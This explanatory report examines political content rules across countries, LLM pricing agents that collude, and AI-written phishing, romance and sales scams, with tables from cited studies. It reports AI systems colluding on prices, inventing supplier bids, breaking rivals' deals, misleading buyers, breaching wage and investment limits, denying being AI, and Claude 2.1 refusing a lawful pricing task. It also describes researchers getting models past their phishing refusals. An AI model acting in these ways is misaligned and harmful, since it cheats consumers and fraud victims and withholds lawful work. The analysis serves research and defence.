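| Context | The hospital closure, but not whether the town is calm or close to a riot |
| Speaker | Nothing. The user may be a nurse, a party leader or a student with an assignment |
| Intent | To save the hospital, if the user is honest |
| Content and form | A direct call to walk somewhere, with no call to harm anyone |
| Extent | Nothing. The user may print 50 copies or post it to 500,000 followers |
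| Likelihood of harm | Very little, beyond the risk of a blocked road |

The model can assess the content but has to infer most of the rest. Even the significance of the missing permit depends on the country. In mainland China, organisers need police permission, so the leaflet would call people to an unlawful march. In England, organisers don't need a permit but normally have to give the police six days' notice. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's 2020 guidance on peaceful assembly, failing to notify the authorities doesn't make it unlawful for people to take part.

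Outside China, a good reply would be a peacefully worded leaflet with a short note about checking local rules on advance notice and road closures. This would help the organiser and perhaps make the march safer. A refusal would protect hardly anyone, since the user could write the same three lines without the model.

If the user adds "bring bottles for the police", the user's country no longer matters. The model should decline to write that line, but could still offer the peaceful version. Existing rules against inciting violence cover this case without a separate category for social order.

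A service that follows Chinese rules would probably refuse the original request or advise the user to contact the authorities. A keyword filter might also block an official's question about how to process applications for marches, because the question would contain the same words.

### One model and two countries

Suppose country A expects a model to refuse at least 95% of requests for such leaflets, and country B expects it to refuse no more than 5%. These figures are borrowed from the Chinese standard for illustration, and few countries have a rule like B's. If the model has no information about the user's location, it has a single refusal rate $r$ for both countries, which would have to satisfy

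$$r \geq 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad r \leq 0.05$$

No single refusal rate can satisfy both countries, however good the training. Suppose the service correctly identifies the country for a share $q$ of users in each place, refuses everyone it places in A, and answers everyone else. The refusal rate is then $q$ in A and $1 - q$ in B, so both countries are satisfied only if $q$ is at least 0.95. Satisfying both therefore depends on locating users accurately, which is a system-level task.

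A developer can avoid having to locate users by following the stricter rule everywhere. This requires only one model and one set of tests, but it lets the most restrictive government control what people in every other country can ask. If the developer did this for many countries, the model would also have to avoid discussing Falun Gong to satisfy China, insulting the king to satisfy Thailand, and much else.

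Using one permissive model with a different filter for each country keeps the restrictions local. This is the most attractive option for a hosted service, because changing a filter takes far less work than retraining a model. But it would not satisfy China's standard, which tests what the model writes before any filter acts. Travellers and people who hide their location would also sometimes get the wrong country's rules.

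Separate versions of the weights would meet that requirement. Perplexity's retraining of R1 suggests that changing a model's political behaviour costs far less than building a new model. But the developer would have to test and update every version, and a safety fix that works in one might fail in another. People would also compare the versions, and a company whose versions give different accounts of the same massacre would struggle to defend either as its honest best effort.

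The developer could instead train one model to follow whichever country's rules appear in its instructions. This is flexible, but customers could also use the model for censorship, since it can already apply any government's list of forbidden subjects. A developer that deliberately built in this ability would have to monitor and restrict its use.

Companies can also stay out of a market, as most of the developers in AIR 2024 did with mainland China. This avoids the conflict for the company but leaves users there with models that all follow the same rules.

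Options that depend on location do not work for downloaded weights, because the person who runs the model supplies its instructions and can state any country. The developer therefore has to build any political limits into the weights, where they apply to everyone until somebody retrains the model.

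## Unfair market practices

Most countries forbid competitors to agree on prices, so a developer can train one model to refuse requests for help fixing prices everywhere. This training can work when a person openly asks for help with a cartel. It does little to stop an agent that runs a business from keeping prices high without being asked. In experiments, pricing agents have kept prices high while following lawful instructions, often without writing anything a filter could reasonably block.

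### When a person asks

Suppose the baker who wondered what to charge for bread now asks a model to "draft a message to the other three bakeries suggesting that none of us sells a loaf for under three euros until March." The request includes the competitors, the price and the period, which is enough to recognise it as price-fixing. Ideally, the model would decline, explain that such agreements are illegal in most places, and offer to help the baker set a price independently.

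Models could refuse requests for help with unfair market practices much more often than they do, given that twelve of them averaged only about 0.50 on market practices in AIR-Bench Live. A filter could also help if the developer gave it a written policy on anticompetitive conduct. The policy would need an exception for people such as compliance officers, who may want to show their staff a realistic cartel e-mail.

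A baker who wanted to fix prices without being detected would ask the model for "a friendly note to the other bakeries about the cost of flour" and let them infer that they should all raise prices. Neither the model nor the filter could then distinguish the request from an ordinary complaint about costs.

### Two sellers who cannot talk

An agent that sets prices for a shop receives no suspicious request. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two such agents in a simulated market, each working for one of two firms with similar products that cost 1 to make. In each of 300 rounds both agents set a price, then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. They had no other way to communicate, and the researchers did not tell them that the competitor was a program.

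Customers in this market follow a standard formula. With the currency unit set to 1, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2 - p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2 - p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2 - p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. A firm that cuts its price therefore gains customers from its rival and some who would otherwise have stayed at home.

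The researchers compared the agents' prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive price of about 1.47, each firm earns 22.29, and neither could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each. Two separate firms would find that price hard to sustain because, by the formula, a firm that cut its price to 1.70 would earn about 41 in that round, while its rival's profit would fall to about 22.

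Each agent's prompt gave the production cost, a price ceiling, the results of the last 100 rounds and the notes the agent had written for itself in the previous round. It also told the agent that its top priority was the user's long-run profit. The researchers then added one of two endings:

- The profit wording told the agent to explore different strategies but said it "should not take actions which undermine profitability".
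- The undercutting wording encouraged bolder experiments and added that pricing below the competitor "will typically lead to more product sold".

Neither version mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

The main experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4, now long outdated. It was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price in a trial with no competitor. Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three trial runs, and in one refusal it wrote that its advice "could potentially manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". It had no competitor to collude with, so it was refusing a lawful task.

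Fish and colleagues ran the two-firm market 21 times with each wording and measured prices over the last 50 rounds. Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. The undercutting wording led to an average price of 1.69. The profit wording led to much higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to a monopolist's.

When the researchers asked agents with each wording whether charging less than the competitor usually increases sales, all 20 answers from each group were yes, so the undercutting wording did not work by teaching them this. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one firm had a better product, and when the two firms used different wordings. In the last case, the firm with the undercutting wording earned more than its rival.

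When someone asked GPT-4 in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into a cartel, it answered that it would not and that such conduct is illegal in many places. The answer was reasonable, but it did not predict how GPT-4 would set prices, so a shopkeeper could not have learned that by asking.

### Measuring how close prices come to a monopoly

Economists often use a collusion index to compare such results. It places the observed profit $\pi$ on a scale between the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

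$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

An index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. The firms earned 27.19 on average, so

$$\Delta = \frac{27.19 - 22.29}{33.75 - 22.29} \approx 0.43$$

Some researchers calculate the index from prices instead, which can give quite a different value. The next table shows both versions. The third row comes from a test in which the researchers told GPT-4 to prefer profit now to profit later.

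| Model and instructions | Average price | Average profit per firm | Index from profit | Index from price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording, prefer profit now | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 | 1 |

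GPT-5.2 looks less collusive than GPT-4 when measured by profit, but more collusive when measured by price. If both its firms had charged 1.79 in every round, each would have earned about 32.5. They earned much less, so prices must have varied considerably between runs, between the two firms or over time. Customers care about the price, so the profit index can understate the harm to them, especially when a firm charges more than a monopolist would.

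GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, came out two years after the first experiment and reasons far better than GPT-4, but it still set prices well above the competitive level. In a follow-up study, Fish and colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models, so the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

### Notes about price wars

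In economic theory, prices can stay high without an agreement because a firm may forgo a profitable price cut if it expects its rival to respond with cuts of its own. Fish and colleagues looked for this reasoning in the plans the agents had written for themselves. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one.

The researchers then tested whether such sentences affect prices. They took finished runs back to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence such as "avoid a price war", and let it set the price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. Replacing the plans also erased the agent's other notes, which could itself have affected the price. But the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects, which suggests that their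 content mattered.

The agents retaliated mildly. With the profit wording, an agent's next price was about one cent lower when its rival had charged 10 cents less. With the undercutting wording, it was only about a fifth of a cent lower, a difference too small to distinguish clearly from chance. Fear of a price war was therefore probably only part of the reason for the high prices.

A filter that reads these plans would find very little to flag. Only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war, and ordinary business textbooks also advise avoiding one. The agent's only other output was a price. Whether 1.79 is fair depends on costs, demand and the rival's behaviour, which the filter could not determine from the price alone.

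### Agents that can write to each other

Agents can also divide a market instead of raising every price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested agents running firms that chose how much of several products to make, with prices depending on total supply. The agents split the products among themselves, which reduces the competition each firm faces for what it sells.

When agents can exchange messages, they often propose such arrangements openly. The safety-testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent handles stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and each try to finish with the most money.

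In the Arena, a business simulation by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier Claude models but also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that a later model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one of three competing models to propose price collusion in the Arena. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

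With so few runs, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many e-mails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. But even after Andon Labs adjusted for this difference, Fable 5 sent e-mails about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

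Agents do not always keep such agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a run from summer 2026 in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could e-mail one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then charged $2.14. This saved customers one cent a bottle, because Sol needed to undercut the agreed price only slightly.

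Opus 5 finished the vending test with the most money, an average of $11,182. It also invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechRepublic cautions that the same model might behave differently in a real business. A model might treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is fair, as in poker, but that would be reassuring only if it could always distinguish a game from a real business.

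Filters are more useful when sellers can message each other than in the silent market. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a DeepSeek R1 agent that told other sellers, "Avoid undercutting. Align for mutual gain." A guard model with a written policy on price agreements could stop this message as easily as the baker's, but it would have to check messages between agents as well as conversations with users.

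### Rewards for winning customers

The agents in these markets had ordinary training and got the goal of making money only from their instructions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied the effects of training a model to win customers. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronic products. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said which pitch they preferred and why. One training method used only the winning pitches, and another also taught the model to predict the customers' comments.

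The next table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version (50% is a tie) and how many of its pitches misrepresented the product.

| Model | Training | Share of contests won | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | Pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
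| Llama 3.1 8B | Pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the pitches' appeal was not limited to another model.

The sales results only weakly support El and Zou's description of a bargain in which models gain customers by giving up honesty. Their headline comparison, a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deception, takes one figure from each of Llama's two training methods. The 14.0% increase is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. Qwen's misleading pitches increased more, but it gained almost no customers.

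The evidence was stronger in the researchers' tests on elections and social media, although Llama's social media posts became more accurate after training. Across all the tests, the average rate of harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. A company that trains its sales agent on purchases alone should therefore check the agent's claims separately.

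Misleading pitches fall under consumer protection more than competition law, but violations of either can result from rewarding a narrow measure of success. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) examines this problem more broadly with EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which an agent trades, quotes prices, advises clients, sets wages or runs a sales platform. Violations include illegally low wages, hidden fees, unequal treatment and misuse of private data, but the test has no category for collusion.

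The researchers built matching cases with three sources of pressure. In some, the agent had only a performance target. In others, the user asked it to break the rule, and in the rest someone else, such as a manager or client, asked it to. The figures below are the share of the agents' actions that broke a rule.

| Model | Target only | User asks | Someone else asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
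| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 17.3% | 32.6% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.0% | 30.4% | 26.7% |
| o3-mini | 18.0% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.9% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 43.1% | 48.1% |

Across all cases, the rates ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Six of the eight models broke the rules more often when a user asked them to, so better refusal training would help those models. It would help GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 much less, because about a tenth of their actions broke a rule when nobody had asked them to.

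The contrast was most striking for limits on the size of an investment. No model exceeded the limit when a user asked it to, but two models exceeded the limit in more than 90% of their trades when they were given only a target for returns. A plausible explanation is that a request to exceed the limit draws attention to the rule, while a target draws attention away from it.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods and made the target harder to meet every ten periods. In the investment task, all eight models obeyed the limit for the first ten periods. Once no lawful trade could meet the target, they broke the limit in 87.5% of actions on average. In the wage task, five of the eight paid less than the legal minimum of 2,320 yuan after the cost target fell to 2,200. Agents whose targets stayed fixed broke no rules in either task.

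The agents could not both meet the target and follow the rule, and most broke the rule. The simplest precaution is for the business to set targets that an agent can meet lawfully. It can also enforce fixed limits in software, such as by rejecting any wage below the minimum. A fixed limit would not work for collusion, because no single number separates a collusive price from a competitive one.

### Attempts to bring prices down

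*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of remedies. Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1 in the market designed by Fish and colleagues and ran each remedy seven times with each wording. The index in the next table uses prices, so a negative value means the agents charged less than the competitive price.

| Remedy | Average price, profit wording | Index, profit wording | Runs above the competitive price | Index, undercutting wording |
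|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Penalty for high prices | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

**Instructions.** The warning told agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalize persistently high prices. With the profit wording, it more than halved the index, but six of seven runs stayed above the competitive price. Replacing the profit wording with the undercutting wording had a larger effect than either the warning or the penalty, and cost nothing. But it still left GPT-4's prices about halfway between the competitive price and a monopolist's, and telling GPT-4 to prefer profit now made no difference. Instructions therefore need to be tested on the model that will set the prices.

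**Monitoring of prices.** In the third row, a simulated regulator watched average prices over 25 rounds. The longer and further a firm charged above the competitive price, the more it lost:

$$\text{profit the agent sees} = \text{profit} - \phi X$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability that the regulator detects the overcharging, and $X$ is a running total of the damage, in which older overcharges gradually count for less. Nobody told the agents about the rule, and Garra found no clear sign that they had inferred it. They saw only lower profits when they charged high prices. The penalty brought prices close to the competitive level while taking less than 5% of profits on average over the last 50 rounds.

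This result is encouraging, but the simulated regulator knew the competitive and monopoly prices exactly, because Garra had calculated them from the formula for demand. A real regulator would have to estimate them, and if its estimates were too low, it would punish firms for honest prices.

**More competition.** Adding a third seller that picked random prices near the old competitive level had the largest effect. Some of this effect came from ordinary competition for customers, so Garra recalculated both benchmarks for three sellers. The agents' prices were below even the new competitive price of 1.39. This remedy is hard to impose because an authority can't simply add a seller to every market that needs one.

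**Limits on communication.** Fish and colleagues' agents could not exchange messages at all, yet prices still rose. Blocking or filtering messages would still be a cheap way to prevent open deals like those in the vending simulations. The agents could then keep prices high only by reacting to each other's prices.

**Training.** Neither Fish and colleagues nor Garra trained a model to price competitively. Differences between Claude versions suggest that training can change how readily an agent joins a cartel, but Andon Labs did not isolate the effect of training. A developer could train agents in simulated markets, where the competitive price is known, and penalise prices above it. However, developers have a commercial incentive not to do this, since a business would probably rather buy an agent that earns more.

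A developer might instead penalise notes about avoiding price wars. That could remove the notes without changing how the agents set prices, much as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning made a model mention fewer of its shortcuts. Garra's warning doesn't seem to have made such notes much less frequent. The agents wrote 503 sentences about price wars in 14 runs with the warning and 1,610 in apparently 42 runs without it, or about 36 and 38 per run.

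### High prices without an agreement

Competition law has a similar difficulty, because a violation usually requires an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Two neighbouring petrol stations can watch each other's signs and charge the same high price for years without breaking either rule, as long as each sets its price independently.

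The agents in the silent market behaved much like the petrol stations. The e-mails in the vending simulations would look far more like an agreement if real companies' agents had sent them. A court would still have to decide whether an agent's promise binds a company that didn't know about it. The economist Timo Klein, whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned in 2020 that self-taught collusion could be very difficult to prosecute because businesses may not know what strategy their algorithm has learned.

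The US Justice Department has signalled that ignorance of what a model did will be a poor excuse. The department's Daniel Glad told competition lawyers in a May 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company that uses a pricing agent should therefore at least keep a record of the agent's instructions, notes and prices, so that someone can later find out why it set those prices.

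Some newer laws deal directly with pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers tools that two or more people use and that use competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such a tool as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the tool's recommended prices. Two shops that give the same language model each other's prices might well be using such a tool. But a court would still need evidence of a conspiracy or coercion, and there is none in the silent market.

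A filter stricter than the law would risk blocking legitimate competition. For example, if it blocked every reply that matched a rival's price, it would stop a shop from matching a discount. The method that Fish and colleagues used to study the agents' notes offers a better test. An authority, or the business itself, could copy a pricing agent, return the copy to an earlier day, and show it an invented price cut by a rival. If the copy repeatedly gave up profit to punish the cut, that would be evidence of a collusive strategy, even if the agent had never written about one.

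## Fraud and fraudulent schemes

A model can recognise a pyramid scheme from its terms, under which most members will lose money. A request for a polite e-mail about a customer's account gives it far less evidence of fraud, since a bank and a thief may need exactly the same words. Language models can write phishing e-mails that many people click on, and in a test from November 2026 most current models ran a simple sales scam when their instructions did not call it a scam. Developers can still train models not to invent lies of their own and to protect the person at the other end of a conversation, neither of which requires the model to work out whether its user is honest.

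### A club and a bank e-mail

A user might ask for a speech to recruit friends into a club. Joining costs €500, members earn €300 for each person they bring in, and the club sells nothing. Another might ask for a short e-mail that thanks a customer and asks them to confirm their account through a link.

A model can judge the club from the request alone. If every member recruits six people, each round is six times as large as the one before. When the recruits run out, about five members in six are in the last round and have each paid €500 and earned nothing. They lose the money even if the person giving the speech believes in the club.

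Twelve models averaged only 0.41 for fraudulent schemes on AIR-Bench Live, so models could refuse such requests far more often. However, a recruiter can still disguise the request.

The bank e-mail is fraud only if the sender is not the bank, and nothing in the request settles that.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use cases like the bank e-mail to argue that *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing message might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many honest messages do. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page, which the model never receives. So the only way to make a model refuse all phishing e-mails is to make it refuse all e-mails. A less strict rule will let some fraud through and also turn away some honest users.

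They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. For phishing they recommend e-mail scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work where the attack arrives. They don't call safety training useless, and they make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They also think it reasonable for a model to refuse all requests for nude images, because this hinders honest users much less than refusing all requests for e-mails would.

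That comparison of costs can decide other cases too. Let $p$ be the share of a certain kind of request that comes from fraudsters, $H$ the harm prevented by refusing one of them, and $C$ the cost of refusing one honest user. Refusing every such request is worthwhile if

$$pH > (1 - p)\,C$$

The model should refuse to write the speech for the pyramid-scheme club, because nearly everyone who asks for it is a fraudster and an honest user loses almost nothing if refused. If one in 1,000 requests for an account e-mail comes from a fraudster, refusing is justified only if the harm prevented per fraudulent request is more than 999 times the loss to each honest user. It probably isn't, because the fraudster could copy a real e-mail from the bank. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning, model-level mitigation is therefore well suited to pyramid schemes but poorly suited to phishing.

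A May 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts some of their points but objects to blanket statements. It argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which requires care. Supporters of model safeguards also argue that refusals stop people who openly state a criminal purpose, and raise the cost of fraud and the skill it requires for everyone else.

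Experiments mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument when a model writes a single message for someone else to send. Refusals stop some openly fraudulent requests, but there is little sign that they make fraud much more expensive. The argument fits less well when the model itself exchanges messages with the victim, because the model then selects each reply.

### Personalised phishing

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models write phishing e-mails aimed at a particular person. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing, and randomly divided them into four groups. For two of the groups, a program built on commercial language models searched the web for information about each person and wrote them an individual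 e-mail.

| E-mail | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by the program | 54% |
| Written by the program, with human corrections | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, any of these figures could easily be off by ten points. The gap between ordinary spam and the rest is too large to be due to chance, but the tie between the program and the experts is much less certain. The program also had an advantage, because the experts wrote one e-mail for their whole group.

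Most of the models refused when the researchers openly asked for a phishing e-mail, but the researchers easily got round the refusals. Heiding and colleagues explain this in much the same way as Narayanan and Kapoor.

A much larger experiment suggests that people still write better phishing e-mails than language models do. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test e-mails to the staff of a German university as part of its security training. This time the human author, a researcher with phishing experience, wrote an individual message to each of 100 people.

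| E-mail | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The study reports the first rate as 10.0% of e-mails sent. Everyone had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming, so all four rates are probably lower than they would be in a real attack.

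Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation by models almost tripled the click rate, but this figure overstates its effect. Personalised e-mails went only to people with information about them online, while most generic e-mails went to people without any. Among staff with public information, click rates for generic e-mails were between 3.3% and 7.6%, averaging about 6%. For comparable people, personalisation therefore increased clicks by roughly 70%. Having more information did not increase clicks further, since the people with the most material online clicked least often.

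The models' main advantage was speed. The human author needed seven minutes per e-mail and got about two clicks per hour of work. The models needed about 45 seconds per e-mail on one rented graphics processor, which works out to about eight clicks per hour without human supervision. Preparing e-mails for 4,010 people cost around $120.

### What phishing earns

Heiding and colleagues estimated how such savings affect a criminal's income. Their model amounts to

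$$\text{profit per hour} = \frac{60}{t}\,(mpq - c) - w$$

where $t$ is the number of minutes a person spends on each e-mail, $m$ is the money from a successful fraud, $p$ is the chance of a click, and $q$ is the share of clicks that lead to a payment. The cost of computing and sending is $c$, and $w$ is the hourly wage the criminal could earn elsewhere. They set $m$ at $136 and $w$ at $5.47, a typical Russian wage. For $q$ they used 2.35%, a figure from ordinary online marketing.

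An expert who spends half an hour on each e-mail loses about $2 an hour compared with taking a normal job. With the program, which needs one minute of a person's time per e-mail, the same fraud earns about $95 an hour. Almost all of this difference comes from the time spent on each e-mail, $t$, because the two kinds of e-mail had nearly the same click rate. The exact profits are unreliable because nobody knows whether victims of fraud pay as often as shoppers do. Building the program would cost about $16,000, which a criminal would recover only after some 10,000 e-mails.

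Refusals that added a minute per e-mail would cut a fraudster's profit from $95 to about $45 an hour, by a rough estimate from the formula. But a fraudster who finds a request that works can reuse it for the whole campaign, so the delay per e-mail soon becomes negligible. The German experiment avoided even this delay by running open-weight models on local hardware.

The outside defences, the university's commercial spam filter and security system, did no better at first, flagging one of 3,949 test e-mails. Czybik and colleagues think a filter could have caught the campaign once someone noticed its repeated sender names. They put more trust in measures that limit the damage after a click, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

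### Older volunteers

Older people are frequent targets of fraud. In 2025, the news agency Reuters tested nine phishing e-mails written by five chatbots on 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Each volunteer received one to three e-mails, and 12 of them (11%) clicked a link. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes the experiment, and *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) gives the detailed results.

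The experiment didn't send anyone an e-mail written by a person, so it can't show whether the chatbots made the fraud more effective. The counts for individual chatbots are also too small to rank them. Meta's 91 e-mails drew eight clicks, and OpenAI's 33 drew none.

Heiding and Lermen also sent 40 requests for scam messages to each of six models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied with at least one of the four kinds of request at least 70% of the time. Meta's chatbot wrote one of the e-mails for the volunteers after a request that openly described the aim as fraud. Some developers' models refused requests that others accepted, so better training could make models refuse more of the requests that are openly fraudulent.

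One volunteer who clicked, a retired doctor of 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam. His bank stopped the payment.

### Romance scams

In a romance scam, the fraudster spends weeks or months becoming the victim's friend or partner before suggesting a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them victims of trafficking held in compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% only found targets and won their trust by text message.

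In late 2024 the researchers also began asking about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said workers used ChatGPT every day. The workers mainly used it to translate, improve the tone of their messages, and draft replies. None of the interviewees described a scam that ran without people, and some said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could win trust by itself. For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with two partners, not knowing that one was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%).

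The volunteers also trusted the program more than the human partners, according to standard questionnaires. But the human partners were university staff with six hours of training who did this as part of their normal jobs, and the program may have done better partly because the staff had other work. The two kinds of partner also recommended different apps. These differences make the experiment weak evidence that a model can keep up a false friendship better than a professional, though it is good evidence that a model can keep one up for a week.

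Three filters did very badly on this kind of fraud. The researchers generated 250 conversations for each of several scams and ran them through each filter one message at a time.

| Filter | Tax scams flagged | Online shopping scams flagged | Romance scams flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% |
| Perspective API | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

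The few flags on romance scams were mistakes. One filter, for example, misclassified a friendly joke about awkwardness as harassment. The two filters that missed every tax scam were designed mainly to detect abusive language, so only Llama Guard's results are very informative about fraud. It caught tax scams because they contain threats and demands. The romance conversations stopped before anyone mentioned an investment, and until then a victim and a fraudster write much like any other new couple. Gressel and colleagues suggest checking whole conversations for patterns such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of money.

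In their last test, they had three models play the false friend and asked them, in several ordinary ways, whether they were AI. No model admitted it in 300 attempts. A model can recognize this question from a single message and answer it truthfully without knowing its user's intentions. Developers could train models to do so whenever someone seems to ask sincerely, unless that person set up the role-play. This would make fully automatic romance scams harder to run. It would do little about the compounds' current methods, because a worker who copies replies by hand can leave out any inconvenient sentence.

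### Current models as sellers

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested ten current models in a scam common on sites for second-hand goods. The seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations, while a second copy of the same model played buyers who ranged from trusting to suspicious.

| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left or no result |
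|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |

Buyers paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, and running the models for both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. People might well be harder to convince, because the buyers were programs that had been instructed to want the furniture and told that the conversation was a simulation.

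The instructions to the seller mentioned neither fraud nor the fact that the furniture didn't exist. An honest seller who was tired of people failing to turn up might have given similar instructions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote in its reasoning that it intended to deliver, an assumption that nothing in its instructions contradicted. In this respect the test confirms Narayanan and Kapoor's point, since the instructions left out the fact that made the sale a fraud.

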